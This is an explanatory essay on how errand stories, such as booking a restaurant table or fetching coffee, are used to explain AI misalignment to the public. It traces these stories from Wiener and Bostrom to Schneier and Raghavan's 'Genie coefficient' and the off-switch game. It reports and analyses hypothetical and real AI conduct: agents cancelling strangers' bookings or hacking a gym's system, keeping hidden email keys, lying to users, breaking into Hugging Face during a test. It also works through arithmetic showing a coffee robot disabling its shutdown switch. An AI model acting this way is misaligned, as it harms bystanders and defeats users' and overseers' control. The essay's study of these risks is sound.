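# Everyday errand examples as a way to explain AI misalignment to the public

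## What is an errand example, and what is it meant to explain?

An errand example is a story, invented or real, in which someone asks an artificial intelligence (AI) to do an ordinary chore, such as fetching coffee or booking a table, and the AI does it in a way nobody wanted. People tell these stories to explain misalignment, which is when an AI system pursues something other than what the people it serves want. The other common way to explain misalignment is apocalyptic framing, which means warning people that AI could lead to human extinction or to humans permanently losing control of their future.

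Chores are a natural subject because companies now sell AI to do them. In April, Siya Madikane of Google announced in *Booking restaurants in South Africa has just got easier* (2026) that the company's search engine would book tables for South African diners. Meta launched an assistant called Muse in Britain on 24 November 2026, with the reservation platform OpenTable among its partners. By the end of that month, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026), British restaurants were reporting trouble with automated booking requests, though nobody had published figures on how common this was. As recently as February, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the evidence, had listed planning and booking travel among the things such systems could not do.

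A system of this kind is an AI agent, which is an AI model with access to tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment card, so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. If a chatbot misunderstands a question about restaurants, the user can ignore the bad answer, but an agent that misunderstands may make a booking the user didn't want. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its counterparts in four other countries, says that agents work on "underspecified objectives". Users leave most of what they want unsaid, and the agent has to fill in the rest.

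### What the words mean

*Misalignment Risks*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, counts a system as goal-directed if it consistently acts in ways that lead to particular outcomes, even in new situations. A system can "pursue" a goal in this sense without feelings or malice, although the word sounds like a claim about a machine's mind.

"What people want" can also mean several things. CeSIA illustrates this with the order "fetch coffee". An assistant could follow the literal words, or it could follow the intended meaning and make the coffee the way you like it. It could also suggest tea because coffee is bad for you, or override you altogether for your own good. Most researchers who talk about alignment have in mind following the intended meaning, and an errand example should use that sense.

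Specification gaming means satisfying an instruction or score literally while defeating its purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm learning to stack Lego. The designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded the system for the height of the red block's bottom face. The system flipped the red block upside down, which raised its bottom face without stacking it on the blue block.

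Writing better instructions won't work as a general method, because no list of exceptions could rule out every unwanted result. In *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026), Engadget wondered whether a man whose agent broke into a gym's software should have asked for a class "without hacking anything", which it found awfully specific. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) borrows a joke from a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, in which one person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, is told yes, can't find it, and learns that it is in the cells of the eggplant. People usually avoid such misunderstandings because they share a great deal of context and ask when they are unsure.

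Power-seeking means gaining resources, access or protection from shutdown because these help with almost any goal. CeSIA gives money as the human parallel, because having more of it usually helps with whatever you are trying to do.

### A table for four on Friday

Suppose Ruth tells her AI assistant to book a table for four at Marino's on Friday. The assistant can use her email, calendar and payment card. Marino's is full on Friday. A sensible human assistant would tell her, and perhaps offer Thursday or the restaurant across the road, but the software might do something else.

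The assistant might misread the restaurant's calendar, take Saturday's column for Friday's, and report that everything is in order. Four people then turn up on Friday and have nowhere to sit. This is an ordinary mistake rather than misalignment, because the assistant was trying to arrange dinner on Friday, and a more accurate assistant with the same aim would have got it right. Schneier and Raghavan make the same distinction when they say that an agent that fetches the second quarter's figures when you asked for the third's has simply failed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise treats fabricated facts and faulty reasoning as reliability problems and covers misalignment in a different section.

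Carter Musheno defines misalignment more broadly in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer for the Washington think tank CSIS. Under this definition, a system is misaligned whenever its behaviour diverges from what developers or users intended, including when a model misses the context and advises you to walk to the car wash. The wrong date could count too. The narrow definition seems better for explaining things to the public. If every bug is misalignment, the word adds nothing to "bug", and the sensible response would be to wait for the next version.

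The assistant might also book a table for four at Marino's on a Friday three weeks from now, or this Friday at the Marino's in another city. Either booking fits the wording of the request, but neither gives Ruth the dinner she wanted. Schneier and Raghavan name this sort of behaviour after Dionysus, the god who granted King Midas's wish for a golden touch exactly as worded. It is specification gaming, which usually counts as misalignment, but here that depends on what the assistant knew. If it had no way of telling which city Ruth lives in, it made a bad guess, but if it had her address and calendar and went ahead because any confirmed booking would complete the task, it was pursuing a different goal from hers.

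In the harmful shortcut, the assistant finds that the restaurant's website lets anyone cancel any reservation, so it cancels a stranger's table for four and gives it to Ruth. She gets the right restaurant on the right night, but she would be appalled if she knew how. Schneier and Raghavan compare this to the golem of Prague, which did its job and trampled whatever stood nearby. The shortcut counts as misalignment because Ruth didn't want to take anyone else's table, even though she never said so. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) classed the gym incident the same way, as specification gaming.

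The example of the stranger's table would not count if Ruth had said she didn't care who lost a table, because the assistant would be doing what she wanted and the wrong would be hers. It also would not count if hidden text on a web page had tricked the assistant into cancelling bookings, because that would be an attack by an outsider. Schneier and Raghavan leave such attacks out of their category for this reason.

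Finally, suppose the assistant needs a confirmation code from Ruth's email, and she grants it access for this one task. It collects the code, then creates and stores a permanent key to the account in case it needs access again. Ruth has lost nothing and may never notice. But access to her email is useful for bookings, refunds and almost any later task, and if she tries to withdraw it, there is now a key she doesn't know about. This is a small instance of power-seeking, and it is misaligned because Ruth agreed to a single use. In real life, one stored key would prove little, since software keeps logins for many mundane reasons. It matters whether the system keeps the key because access is useful to it, and who granted the access. The Australian guidance describes email assistants that can write to any inbox because an organisation set the permissions too broadly, which is human carelessness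 rather than power-seeking by the agent.

These cases can be sorted roughly by what happens as the assistant gets more capable. Wrong dates become rarer, and literal misreadings may too, since a better model is better at guessing what Ruth meant. Cases like the cancelled booking need not become rarer. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good learning algorithm can find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss, and a less capable assistant might never have found the hole in the restaurant's website. Understanding Ruth does not remove the problem either, because a system could predict that she would object and cancel the stranger's table anyway.

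Ruth's story is about a gap between an instruction and its purpose. It leaves out cases where the instructions are fine but a system has learned the wrong goal in training, which can also cause misalignment. CeSIA reproduces a hypothetical dialogue from DeepMind in which an assistant has somehow acquired the goal of scheduling restaurant visits. The user would rather have a video call, to avoid getting sick. The assistant works this out but lies about what vaccination does to get the user to the restaurant, and better wording of the request would not have prevented the lie.

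### The same idea, told as a catastrophe

An apocalyptic version might begin some years from now, when a restaurant chain puts a far more capable system in charge of reservations and tells it to keep the booking sheet full. Outages and interfering managers leave gaps in the sheet, so the system copies itself onto other companies' computers, gathers money, and takes over the accounts of anyone who could switch it off. By the time people try, they can't. The booking sheet stays full and everyone dies, although the system was never hostile to people.

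This is the old thought experiment about a machine that turns the world into paper clips, with tables instead of clips. As in Ruth's story, the system follows the order literally and keeps its access because access is useful. But the two stories differ greatly in framing, which means selecting some aspects of an issue so that a particular problem, cause, judgement or remedy stands out.

| | Ruth's table | The full booking sheet |
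|---|---|---|
| Stakes | A spoiled evening, for Ruth or a stranger | Everyone's life |
| Distance in time | This week | An unnamed future year |
| Who acts | A product on Ruth's phone, using access she gave it | A system that does not exist yet, and the company behind it |
| What the listener could do | Limit the assistant's access, approve each action | Support laws or treaties; nothing much at home |

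Researchers have also described how the catastrophe might happen. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews several detailed accounts of how humans might lose control of AI, including one by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that runs from misalignment and self-preservation to an irreversible loss of control. But the catastrophe story compresses many contested steps into a few sentences. *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for such an outcome: systems capable of undermining human control, a tendency to use that capability, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Experts disagree about whether extinction is plausible under those conditions. Ruth's story requires the listener to accept much less.

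The last row of the table is also less favourable to the errand than it first appears. The Australian Signals Directorate tells individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and have a person review and approve what they do. Ruth can follow all of this advice tonight. It protects her inbox, and perhaps the strangers on the waiting list, but it doesn't affect how a company trains its next model.

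Researchers who study risk messages use "efficacy" to mean the belief that a remedy works (response efficacy) and that one can help bring it about (self-efficacy). Someone might feel confident handling a permissions screen but have no idea what to do about AI development. Fatalism is the belief that an outcome will happen whatever anyone does. It differs from fear because a frightened person may still think the danger is avoidable.

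### Everyday harms are a different subject

Errand examples are easy to confuse with everyday-harm messages, which are about what AI does to jobs, children or relationships. Both are domestic in scale and concern the present, but an everyday-harm message need not involve misalignment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of one online labour platform where, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. This harm did not involve misalignment, since the writers lost work because clients were happy with the text the software produced.

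Relationships are a less clear case. In the same survey of the evidence, some studies link heavy use of AI companions (chatbots for emotional company) with more loneliness, while others find that chatbots reduce it. If a company rewarded its companion for time spent chatting, and the chatbot learned to make users dependent, that would be specification gaming, much like the recommendation systems CeSIA describes, which maximise watch time by promoting polarising material. The message "chatbots are making people lonely" doesn't, on its own, explain that mechanism.

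A poll in which people worry more about their jobs than about extinction compares an everyday harm with an apocalypse. It doesn't include an errand example like Ruth's, so it isn't evidence that such examples work.

### Three tests for an example

An errand example has to teach the idea correctly. A reader who understands Ruth's story can explain why the wrong date differs from the stranger's cancelled booking, and can recognise the pattern in a new case, such as an assistant that deletes the emails in an inbox it was asked to tidy (Engadget reported that a Meta executive's agent kept deleting emails). A reader has misunderstood the example if they conclude that AI is buggy, that Ruth should have phrased things better, or that the assistant was hostile to the stranger.

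An errand example also has to persuade listeners to take misalignment more seriously or be more willing to support doing something about it. Understanding the example does not guarantee this, because a listener can follow every step and still dismiss the problem since it only involved a restaurant.

The message also has to leave people willing to act, whether by changing a setting or backing a law on testing. For that, they need to believe that action can make a difference. A message can persuade people that the danger is real and still fail here if they also come to believe that nothing will stop it. A survey that measures only worry cannot distinguish people who are willing to act from people who have given up.

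## Where did errand examples come from?

The oldest versions are stories about wishes. King Midas gets his golden touch from Dionysus, but it also turns his food and his daughter to gold. Tithonus receives immortality but not youth, and withers without dying. A sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water while his master is away, then can't make it stop. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on a talisman for £200. Soon afterwards, his son is killed by machinery at the factory where he works, and the company sends the family £200.

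Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, brought these tales into the argument about computers. He told them to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago on 27 December 1959, and *Science* published the lecture the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). In it, he argued against the belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what its makers put in, and that they can therefore always interfere with it. He pointed to checkers programs that could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice.

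Later writers mostly use the broom to show that an order can be incomplete. Wiener was at least as interested in speed. If the boy had needed to look up the stopping spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. Wiener also gave a commercial version, in which someone programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity. The owner can switch the factory off, but he goes bankrupt with a mountain of bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

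In the same lecture, Wiener also imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game don't match what the country wants, the machine might win by those rules while the country is destroyed. The everyday example and the catastrophic one therefore appeared together from the start, and both made the point that the purpose people put into a machine had better be the one they really want, "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

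One of Wiener's tales, the fisherman and the genie from the *Arabian Nights*, fits badly because the genie has vowed to kill the fisherman who releases him. He acts out of malice, not because he takes words literally. A listener who remembers him could easily conclude that the danger is a hostile machine.

### Paper clips and a burning building

The paper clip example comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, who was writing for other academics. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) discusses superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom suggested a superintelligence that cares only about making as many paper clips as possible, and resists any attempt to change that goal, to show that such a machine need not share human motives. Later in the paper, well-meaning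 programmers make a big mistake in designing a machine's goals, and it starts turning first the earth and then growing portions of space into paper clip factories.

Paper clips are so dull that nobody could suspect the machine of hatred or ambition. But Bostrom's original story is not quite an errand example, because nobody in it orders any paper clips. In later retellings, including Schneier and Raghavan's, somebody tells the machine to maximise production, which turns a story about badly built goals into one about a badly chosen order. Bostrom was fairly relaxed about orders, because he thought people could ask a superintelligence to help them work out what they meant by a request. He also concluded that the overall risk was probably lowest if people built superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care.

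Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI, used a more urgent request as an example in 2007. His blog post *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* asks readers to imagine sitting in a wheelchair outside a burning building while their elderly mother is inside. They have an "Outcome Pump", an imaginary device that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome happens. It doesn't take instructions in English, so the user shows it a photograph of the mother and sets it to favour futures in which she is farther from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body far from the centre, which is the kind of future the device was set to favour.

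The user could add a rule against explosions, but then the mother falls out of a second-floor window and breaks her neck. Each new rule excludes only one disaster. Yudkowsky also asked about rescues that leave her burned or traumatised, or that kill the family dog or a convicted murderer. You would need to settle all of these questions to make the wish safe. He concluded that only a genie that shares all your standards of judgement is safe, and with a genie like that you hardly need to wish. Rational Animations adapted the essay into a YouTube cartoon, *The hidden complexity of wishes* (2023).

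Some critics took the essay to mean that machines will be too dim to know what people want. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note rejecting this. He wrote that the essay was about how much would have to go into what a machine *values*, and that he had never claimed a superintelligence couldn't predict human wishes. The distinction matters more now that chatbots are good at guessing what people mean. According to AISafety.info, an introductory site, some people think this ability makes genie-style failures less likely, though researchers are still debating it. If Yudkowsky is right, a story in which the machine simply misunderstands leaves out the harder part of the problem.

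### Mops, brooms and tea

By 2016 some researchers wanted to discuss these problems with engineers who had no patience for talk of superintelligence. Amodei, Olah and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google Brain or OpenAI, wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) for the machine learning community. They complained that discussion of accidents had focused on extreme scenarios, which were unnecessary and led to speculation that "lack[ed] precision". They used a fictional office cleaning robot as their example instead.

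This robot knocks over a vase because that is faster than going round it. If its designers reward it for an office free of messes, it might switch off its vision so that it can't find any, or cover them with something it can't see through. The designers could penalise it for breaking the vase, but they would then also need penalties for damaging the electrical sockets, the walls and everything else in the building. Yudkowsky's example of the mother has the same problem with patches.

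Amodei and colleagues also worried that the robot might experiment with mopping and put a wet mop in an electrical outlet, or bring habits from an office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous. These are ordinary mistakes rather than misalignment, like getting the date wrong for Ruth's table. The paper covered accidents in general, a wider category than misalignment, so the vase is a better example than the mop for explaining misalignment.

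A chore is also simple enough to work through on paper. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) describes a household robot with three rooms to clean. In one version, the attic is worth 1 point, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3, so cleaning the attic and bedroom is worth 2.5, less than the kitchen alone. If the designers simplify by counting every room equally, cleaning two rooms scores higher than cleaning one, and a robot choosing between those options leaves the kitchen dirty.

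Yudkowsky had meanwhile turned to Disney. In a talk to students at Stanford in May 2016, which became MIRI's *AI Alignment*, he used the broom that Mickey Mouse enchants to fill a cauldron in the 1940 film *Fantasia*. Nate Soares, who was then MIRI's executive director, built on this for an audience at Google, and the transcript came out in 2017 as MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. Soares imagined that Mickey programs the broom with a score:

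- 1 if the cauldron is full
- 0 if the cauldron is empty

Mickey's own score would have many more entries. Soares suggested minus 10 if the workshop floods, plus 0.2 if it's funny, and minus 1,000,000 if someone gets killed. Leaving out such entries is the familiar problem from the wish stories.

Soares also points out that although "fill one cauldron" sounds like a job with an end, the broom can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full. It picks the action with the highest *expected* score, and because a full cauldron scores 1 and anything less scores 0, the expected score is the probability that the cauldron is full. If another bucket would raise that probability from 99.9% to 99.95%, fetching it raises the expected score by 0.0005. The flood lowers Mickey's score by 10, but it doesn't affect the broom's, which doesn't include floods. So the broom keeps fetching water, perhaps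 in case the cauldron leaks or "full" means slightly above the brim.

The broom example from *Fantasia* applies only to a system that keeps raising its score for as long as it has the means. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has said that nothing in the real world behaves exactly like that, and that researchers use it as a simplification. Yudkowsky admitted at Stanford that citing the film was arguing from fictional evidence. The broom illustrates what Soares meant, but it isn't evidence that a real product would behave the same way.

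Soares chose the example of Mickey's broom partly because he was tired of the *Terminator* films. He told the magazine Nautilus that Mickey's problem is that the broom does its task all too well, not that it rebels or acquires a will of its own. He thought journalists who expected machines to develop a human desire for power had misunderstood what to worry about.

Miles (2017) used a different chore in *AI "stop button" problem*, a video on the YouTube channel Computerphile. A robot's owner asks it for a cup of tea, sees it about to do something awful on the way, and reaches for the off button. The robot won't let its owner press the button, because it can't deliver tea if it is switched off. A cleverer robot might behave well until the button is out of reach. In a forum thread about the video, *How to solve the artificial intelligence "stop button" problem*, one viewer described the robot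 as about to crush a baby. When Miles retold the story on a podcast, Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021), the obstacle was a vase. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, tells a similar story about a robot sent to fetch coffee.

### Why the stories kept changing size

Halfway through the podcast, Miles dropped the tea example. "I don't like it," he told the host, and he switched to a company that tells an AI to maximise the money in its bank account. He explained that any specific example sounds silly, since nobody would build a machine with general intelligence and ask it for tea. He was also reluctant to say what the machine would do, because whatever he picked would probably be wrong. The bank account example sounded far-fetched too. If you assume a superintelligent maximiser and follow it through, he said, you always end up in "wacky sci-fi territory".

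I think most of the back and forth between homely and apocalyptic versions comes down to this.

 

Chores make good examples because everyone knows what the person wanted, and nobody thinks the broom hates Mickey. But Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Soares and Miles were all trying to explain what a very powerful machine might do, and spilled tea doesn't show why that should worry anyone. So they kept the errand and made the machine more powerful. At Stanford, Yudkowsky gave the cauldron robot galactic-scale technology and had it dump vast amounts of water to become very slightly more certain of success. In the 2007 essay, a stronger Outcome Pump could use a nuclear weapon to move the mother farther from the building. This added power is the whole argument for listeners who accept that such machines are coming, but other listeners probably stop connecting the story to their own lives at that point.

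Amodei and colleagues chose a household example, a robot that might knock over a vase, because they wanted problems that engineers could study with experiments.

Soares has since used a stranger example that doesn't involve a chore. In March 2026 he spoke at Harvard, by then known for co-writing the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that he began by asking the audience to suppose that mad scientists were breeding incredibly intelligent razor crabs and planned to put them in control of Facebook accounts, factories and weapons. He said you might laugh at first, but you should get concerned before the crabs start winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He then showed headlines about language models doing just that. The example is meant to make people uneasy about rising ability, and the crabs, unlike the broom,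 are menacing from the start.

### The Genie coefficient

Security technologist Bruce Schneier was telling the Midas story about AI well before assistants could book anything. In *When AIs Start Hacking* (2021), he warned that a genie can always grant your wish in a way you wish it hadn't. His examples came mostly from simulations and laboratories. In a simulated soccer game, an AI learned to kick the ball out of bounds, because the goalkeeper then had to throw it in and leave the goal undefended. A robot vacuum cleaner meant to stop bumping into things learned to drive backwards, because it had no bump sensors on its back. Schneier thought the messiness of real life would partly protect people in the near term, since an AI needed formal rules and feedback to find loopholes.

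Five years later Schneier and Barath Raghavan, a computer scientist, thought much of that protection had gone. They put this down to the "harness", the ordinary code around an AI model that controls when it is used and its access to tools such as a browser or a payment system. They cite the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Anthropic's Fable to track down a stray scroll bar. Fable found the bug, but Willison came back to discover that it had also opened browsers, written its own screenshot tool and set up a local web server, none of which he had asked for.

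They propose measuring this tendency with a number they call the Genie coefficient, a pun on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. In the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, they defined it as the gap between what a user asked an AI to do and what it did. Taken literally, that definition would give Dionysus a perfect score, since he gave Midas exactly what he asked for. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026), written for the legal and security site Lawfare, has a better definition, which is how far an agent's actions drift from what the person meant.

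They divide the failures into the two types discussed earlier in the example of Ruth's table. A Dionysus genie misreads the request. If you ask for coffee, it buys a coffee plantation or orders a cup for delivery in three weeks. A golem genie gets you what you wanted but does damage along the way. If you ask it to book a flight that the airline lists as sold out, it breaks into the booking database and forces a reservation. If you ask for a concert ticket, it rents servers to pose as millions of buyers in the online queue, crowding out everyone else.

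An agent told to save money on a phone plan might cancel the plan, like Dionysus, or scam a stranger into paying the bill, like the golem. Schneier and Raghavan accept that one botched task can have both faults, and some of their own examples are hard to classify. They count it as a Dionysus failure when an agent seeks a refund for a bad toaster by sending the retailer a legal threat on fake letterhead. But the agent seems to have understood the request, and forgery looks more like the golem's kind of failure.

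Errand examples use the legal idea of a "reasonable person" to decide what counts as a failure. An agent fails if it acts on a reading of the request that no sensible person would have given it. Bringing a friend hot coffee when they wanted iced is an understandable mistake, but snatching a cup from a stranger to give to them is not. There is no formula for deciding such cases, so people have to judge them.

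Schneier and Raghavan would also use the standard to assign blame. Users would be responsible for the plain meaning of their requests, and the AI would be at fault if it departed from that meaning. Chris Heinz, a reader, objected in a comment on the essay that anyone who chooses to use an unreliable tool is responsible for the result, just as a construction company can't excuse a bridge collapse by saying it didn't intend one. An AI can't pay damages, so in practice the argument would probably shift to the company that made it.

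The test would put an agent in a walled-off copy of a real system, with tools it could misuse and some tasks it couldn't complete honestly, such as booking a seat on a sold-out flight. The testers would give the same request in several contexts, weight each failure by the harm it would cause, and judge the agent by its worst behaviour. They would also have to penalise stalling, because an agent that only asked clarifying questions would never do anything unreasonable. They would run the same model in harnesses that allow it more or less freedom, to see which limits prevent misbehaviour. This is still a proposal, and the essays give no scores for any existing system.

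The sharpest reply came in a newsletter post, EHO Musings' *The Genie Problem* (2026). It argues that the coefficient merges "twin problems", vague requests and excess capability. It questions why Fable was allowed to open new browsers at all, and points out that a person you send for coffee doesn't have your bank login and unrestricted network access. The author had just spent a month rebuilding a website with an AI model that wasn't permitted to do such things. In the workflow the post recommends, the model finds the cause of a problem, proposes a three-line change and waits for approval. The post proposes measuring whether an agent stops to ask before it does something consequential that nobody has authorised.

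The problem in the flight example seems to be excess capability rather than a vague request. Everyone knows that "Book me a flight" doesn't include breaking into the airline's database, so better wording wouldn't have helped, though tighter limits might have. Presenting the example as a story about vagueness suggests to listeners that they should phrase requests more carefully, when the more relevant lesson is to check what they have given the assistant access to.

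But the newsletter is unfair to say that Schneier and Raghavan rely on clear instructions and alignment alone. They describe the harness as a place where people can make real interventions, and they want their tests to show which limits to require. Those limits won't prevent every problem, though. Ruth's assistant needed only a browser to cancel the stranger's booking, but it also needed the browser to book a table. An approval step would catch the cancellation if the assistant reported it honestly and Ruth read the request before approving it.

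### Once the errands were real

Older stories used chores to illustrate another point, as Soares did with buckets at Google. Now that companies sell assistants that do chores, the errand itself can be the subject. Raghavan and Schneier open their Lawfare essay with incidents from 2026, including one in which an agent got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, which they wrote for *The Guardian*, sets the flight and the phone plan beside a far more serious case from July. An unreleased OpenAI model, taking a test of its hacking ability, had broken into the AI company Hugging Face to get the answers.

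This resolves Miles's worry about silliness, because people really do ask AI systems to book things and save them money. The storyteller also no longer has to guess what the machine would do. The paper clip story becomes smaller in scale too. Schneier and Raghavan point out that no AI can yet turn the world's production over to paper clips, but one might charge a million of them to your credit card.

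The intended audience has also widened. Wiener was addressing scientists and Bostrom philosophers, whereas Raghavan and Schneier want to persuade ordinary people that they are entitled to an opinion on AI. They write that most people experience AI as something like the weather, vast and beyond their influence. They argue that people can have a view on drug prices without studying molecular biology, and that laws, unions, courts and public opinion eventually shaped earlier technologies, though usually after much preventable damage.

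The drawback of real cases is that they end where the real system stopped. A storyteller could have Mickey's broom flood the world, but the gym story ends with some people losing their places in a class. A listener who hears only that has no particular reason to think about off switches, let alone extinction.

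## How does the argument get from an errand to power-seeking?

Stuart Russell connects the errand to power-seeking in one line, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A robot whose only goal is to bring its owner a coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, as Miles's tea robot does, even though nobody has given it a fear of death or a desire for control.

Suppose the robot scores 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it doesn't. There is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. The robot can prevent this by disabling its switch, but this lowers its score by 0.01, perhaps because of the delay.

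- If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95.
- If it disables the switch, its score is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99.

A robot that picks the option with the higher number disables the switch. With these values, it would do so whenever the chance of a shutdown was above 1%.

The reasoning is the same for a restaurant booking or Bostrom's paper clips as it is for coffee. Some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, which researchers call instrumental convergence. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) lists survival, acquiring tools and resources, and persuading others to do what you want as examples.

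The argument assumes that the robot's goal is fixed, so seeing its owner reach for the switch gives it no reason to reconsider. It also assumes that the robot foresees the shutdown and has some way to prevent it, so the argument doesn't apply to a robot vacuum cleaner that doesn't know it has a switch.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the robot values nothing except the coffee. Suppose it also loses 0.05 for overriding its owner. Disabling the switch now scores 0.94, which is less than 0.95, so the robot leaves the switch alone. But a penalty this small works only when the robot has little to gain by disabling the switch. If the chance of a shutdown rises to 50%, leaving the switch alone scores 0.50, while disabling it still scores 0.94.

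### A robot that isn't sure what you want

Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep machines in a subservient position by turning off the power at strategic moments. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would let them. The paper drops the assumption of a fixed, known goal. Its robot tries to do what is best for a human but isn't certain what that is. The robot can act without asking, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human can let it go ahead or switch it off.

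Suppose Ruth's assistant finds a set menu that requires a non-refundable deposit. It estimates an 80% chance that the menu would please her, which is worth +10 to her, and a 20% chance that it would ruin the evening, which is worth −20.

- Booking without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.
- Doing nothing is worth 0.
- Asking is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because Ruth says no in the bad case.

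In general, if U is the value of the action to the human and E is the average over everything the robot thinks possible, then E[max(U, 0)] is at least max(E[U], 0). The left side is the value of asking, since the human allows the action when U is positive and otherwise stops it, which gives 0. The right side is the best the robot can do alone, when it must choose between acting and doing nothing before it knows whether U is positive. Asking is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

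The coffee robot treats someone pressing the switch as bad luck, but the robot in this game treats it as evidence that its plan was bad, so it has no reason to stop the human.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through one of Russell's own errand examples. An assistant called Rob is considering an expensive hotel for Alice and thinks every value to her from −40 to 60 is equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average, and asking first is worth 18. If Rob is more confident and puts the range at −10 to 90, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is only slightly better, at 40.5. In that case, if Rob misheard Alice's yes or no slightly more than 1% of the time, it would do better to book without asking. Ruth's assistant, which is much less confident, should still ask unless her answers are wrong more than a third of the time.

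So the result is weakest when the robot is confident and the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. This exception is sensible, but a car that wrongly judged its adult passengers to be as unreliable as toddlers would ignore their attempts to switch it off for the same reason.

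The result can fail in other ways too:

- The robot may have another way to find out what the human wants. It could then disable the switch, get the information and decide for itself.
- Each side may know something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a robot can then have a reason to disable the switch even if the human is perfectly rational. Ruth might turn down a good booking because she hasn't seen the email that explains it.
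- The robot may not value information. Neth points out that agents designed to worry especially about worst cases sometimes prefer not to learn more, because the evidence might mislead them.

Designers can't fix all this by making the robot as unsure as possible about what Ruth wants. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes how a robot that is too uncertain asks so often that it becomes too inefficient to be useful. The game also assumes that the robot's aim is the human's good. If training has produced a robot whose only goal is to get coffee, uncertainty about Ruth's tastes won't make it defer to her.

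### The argument on Facebook

In 2019 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published the opinion piece "Don't Fear the Terminator" in *Scientific American*. They argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. LeCun posted the piece on Facebook, where several well-known researchers debated it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread.

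Russell replied with a toy version of the coffee problem. The robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee, a human has some chance of switching it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Pressing the button carries no penalty in this version, so the best plan includes pressing it if there is any chance of a shutdown. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation".

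LeCun gave five answers. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to protect itself, and you can turn it off. Nobody would be stupid enough to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. People could add new terms to its goal whenever it misbehaved. Even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack. A second machine, built only to stop the first, would win if it had similar computing resources. He compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true but no reason to expect anyone to build such cars.

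Zador asked who said that switching off the human was the best plan, since humans might retaliate. Russell answered that it was the best plan in the example as he had defined it. Both were right. Retaliation adds to the penalty for preventing a switch-off, and in the arithmetic above a penalty of more than 0.05 would make the robot leave the switch alone. Russell's example shows that a robot can protect itself without an instinct to do so, but not how large the penalty would be in a real house.

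Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, asked why anyone would build a coffee robot that couldn't tell that coffee isn't worth a life. Russell said that people build machines with the wrong goals all the time, such as social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, because the company had put the wrong goal into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun thought it was unremarkable, because the company had noticed and corrected the problem.

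LeCun agreed with Russell that designing good goals is hard and that people would make mistakes. They disagreed about whether people would always be able to correct a mistake before it became catastrophic. Yoshua Bengio, who moderated much of the discussion, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem, while Russell wasn't willing to risk everyone's lives on the remaining 0.1%.

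In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, AI researcher Alexander Turner wrote that nobody in the exchange had realised they should be debating how likely it is, given our beliefs about an agent's goals, that seeking power is the agent's best plan or that the agent learns to seek power. He also doubted that the thread had significantly changed anyone's mind.

### Does a cup of coffee need that much power?

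LeCun's first answer is the most natural objection to errand examples in general. Fetching a single coffee is a small, finite task. If the robot had a 5% chance of being shut down, it would give up at most 0.05 of a coffee to protect itself, and it would have no use for a factory or an army.

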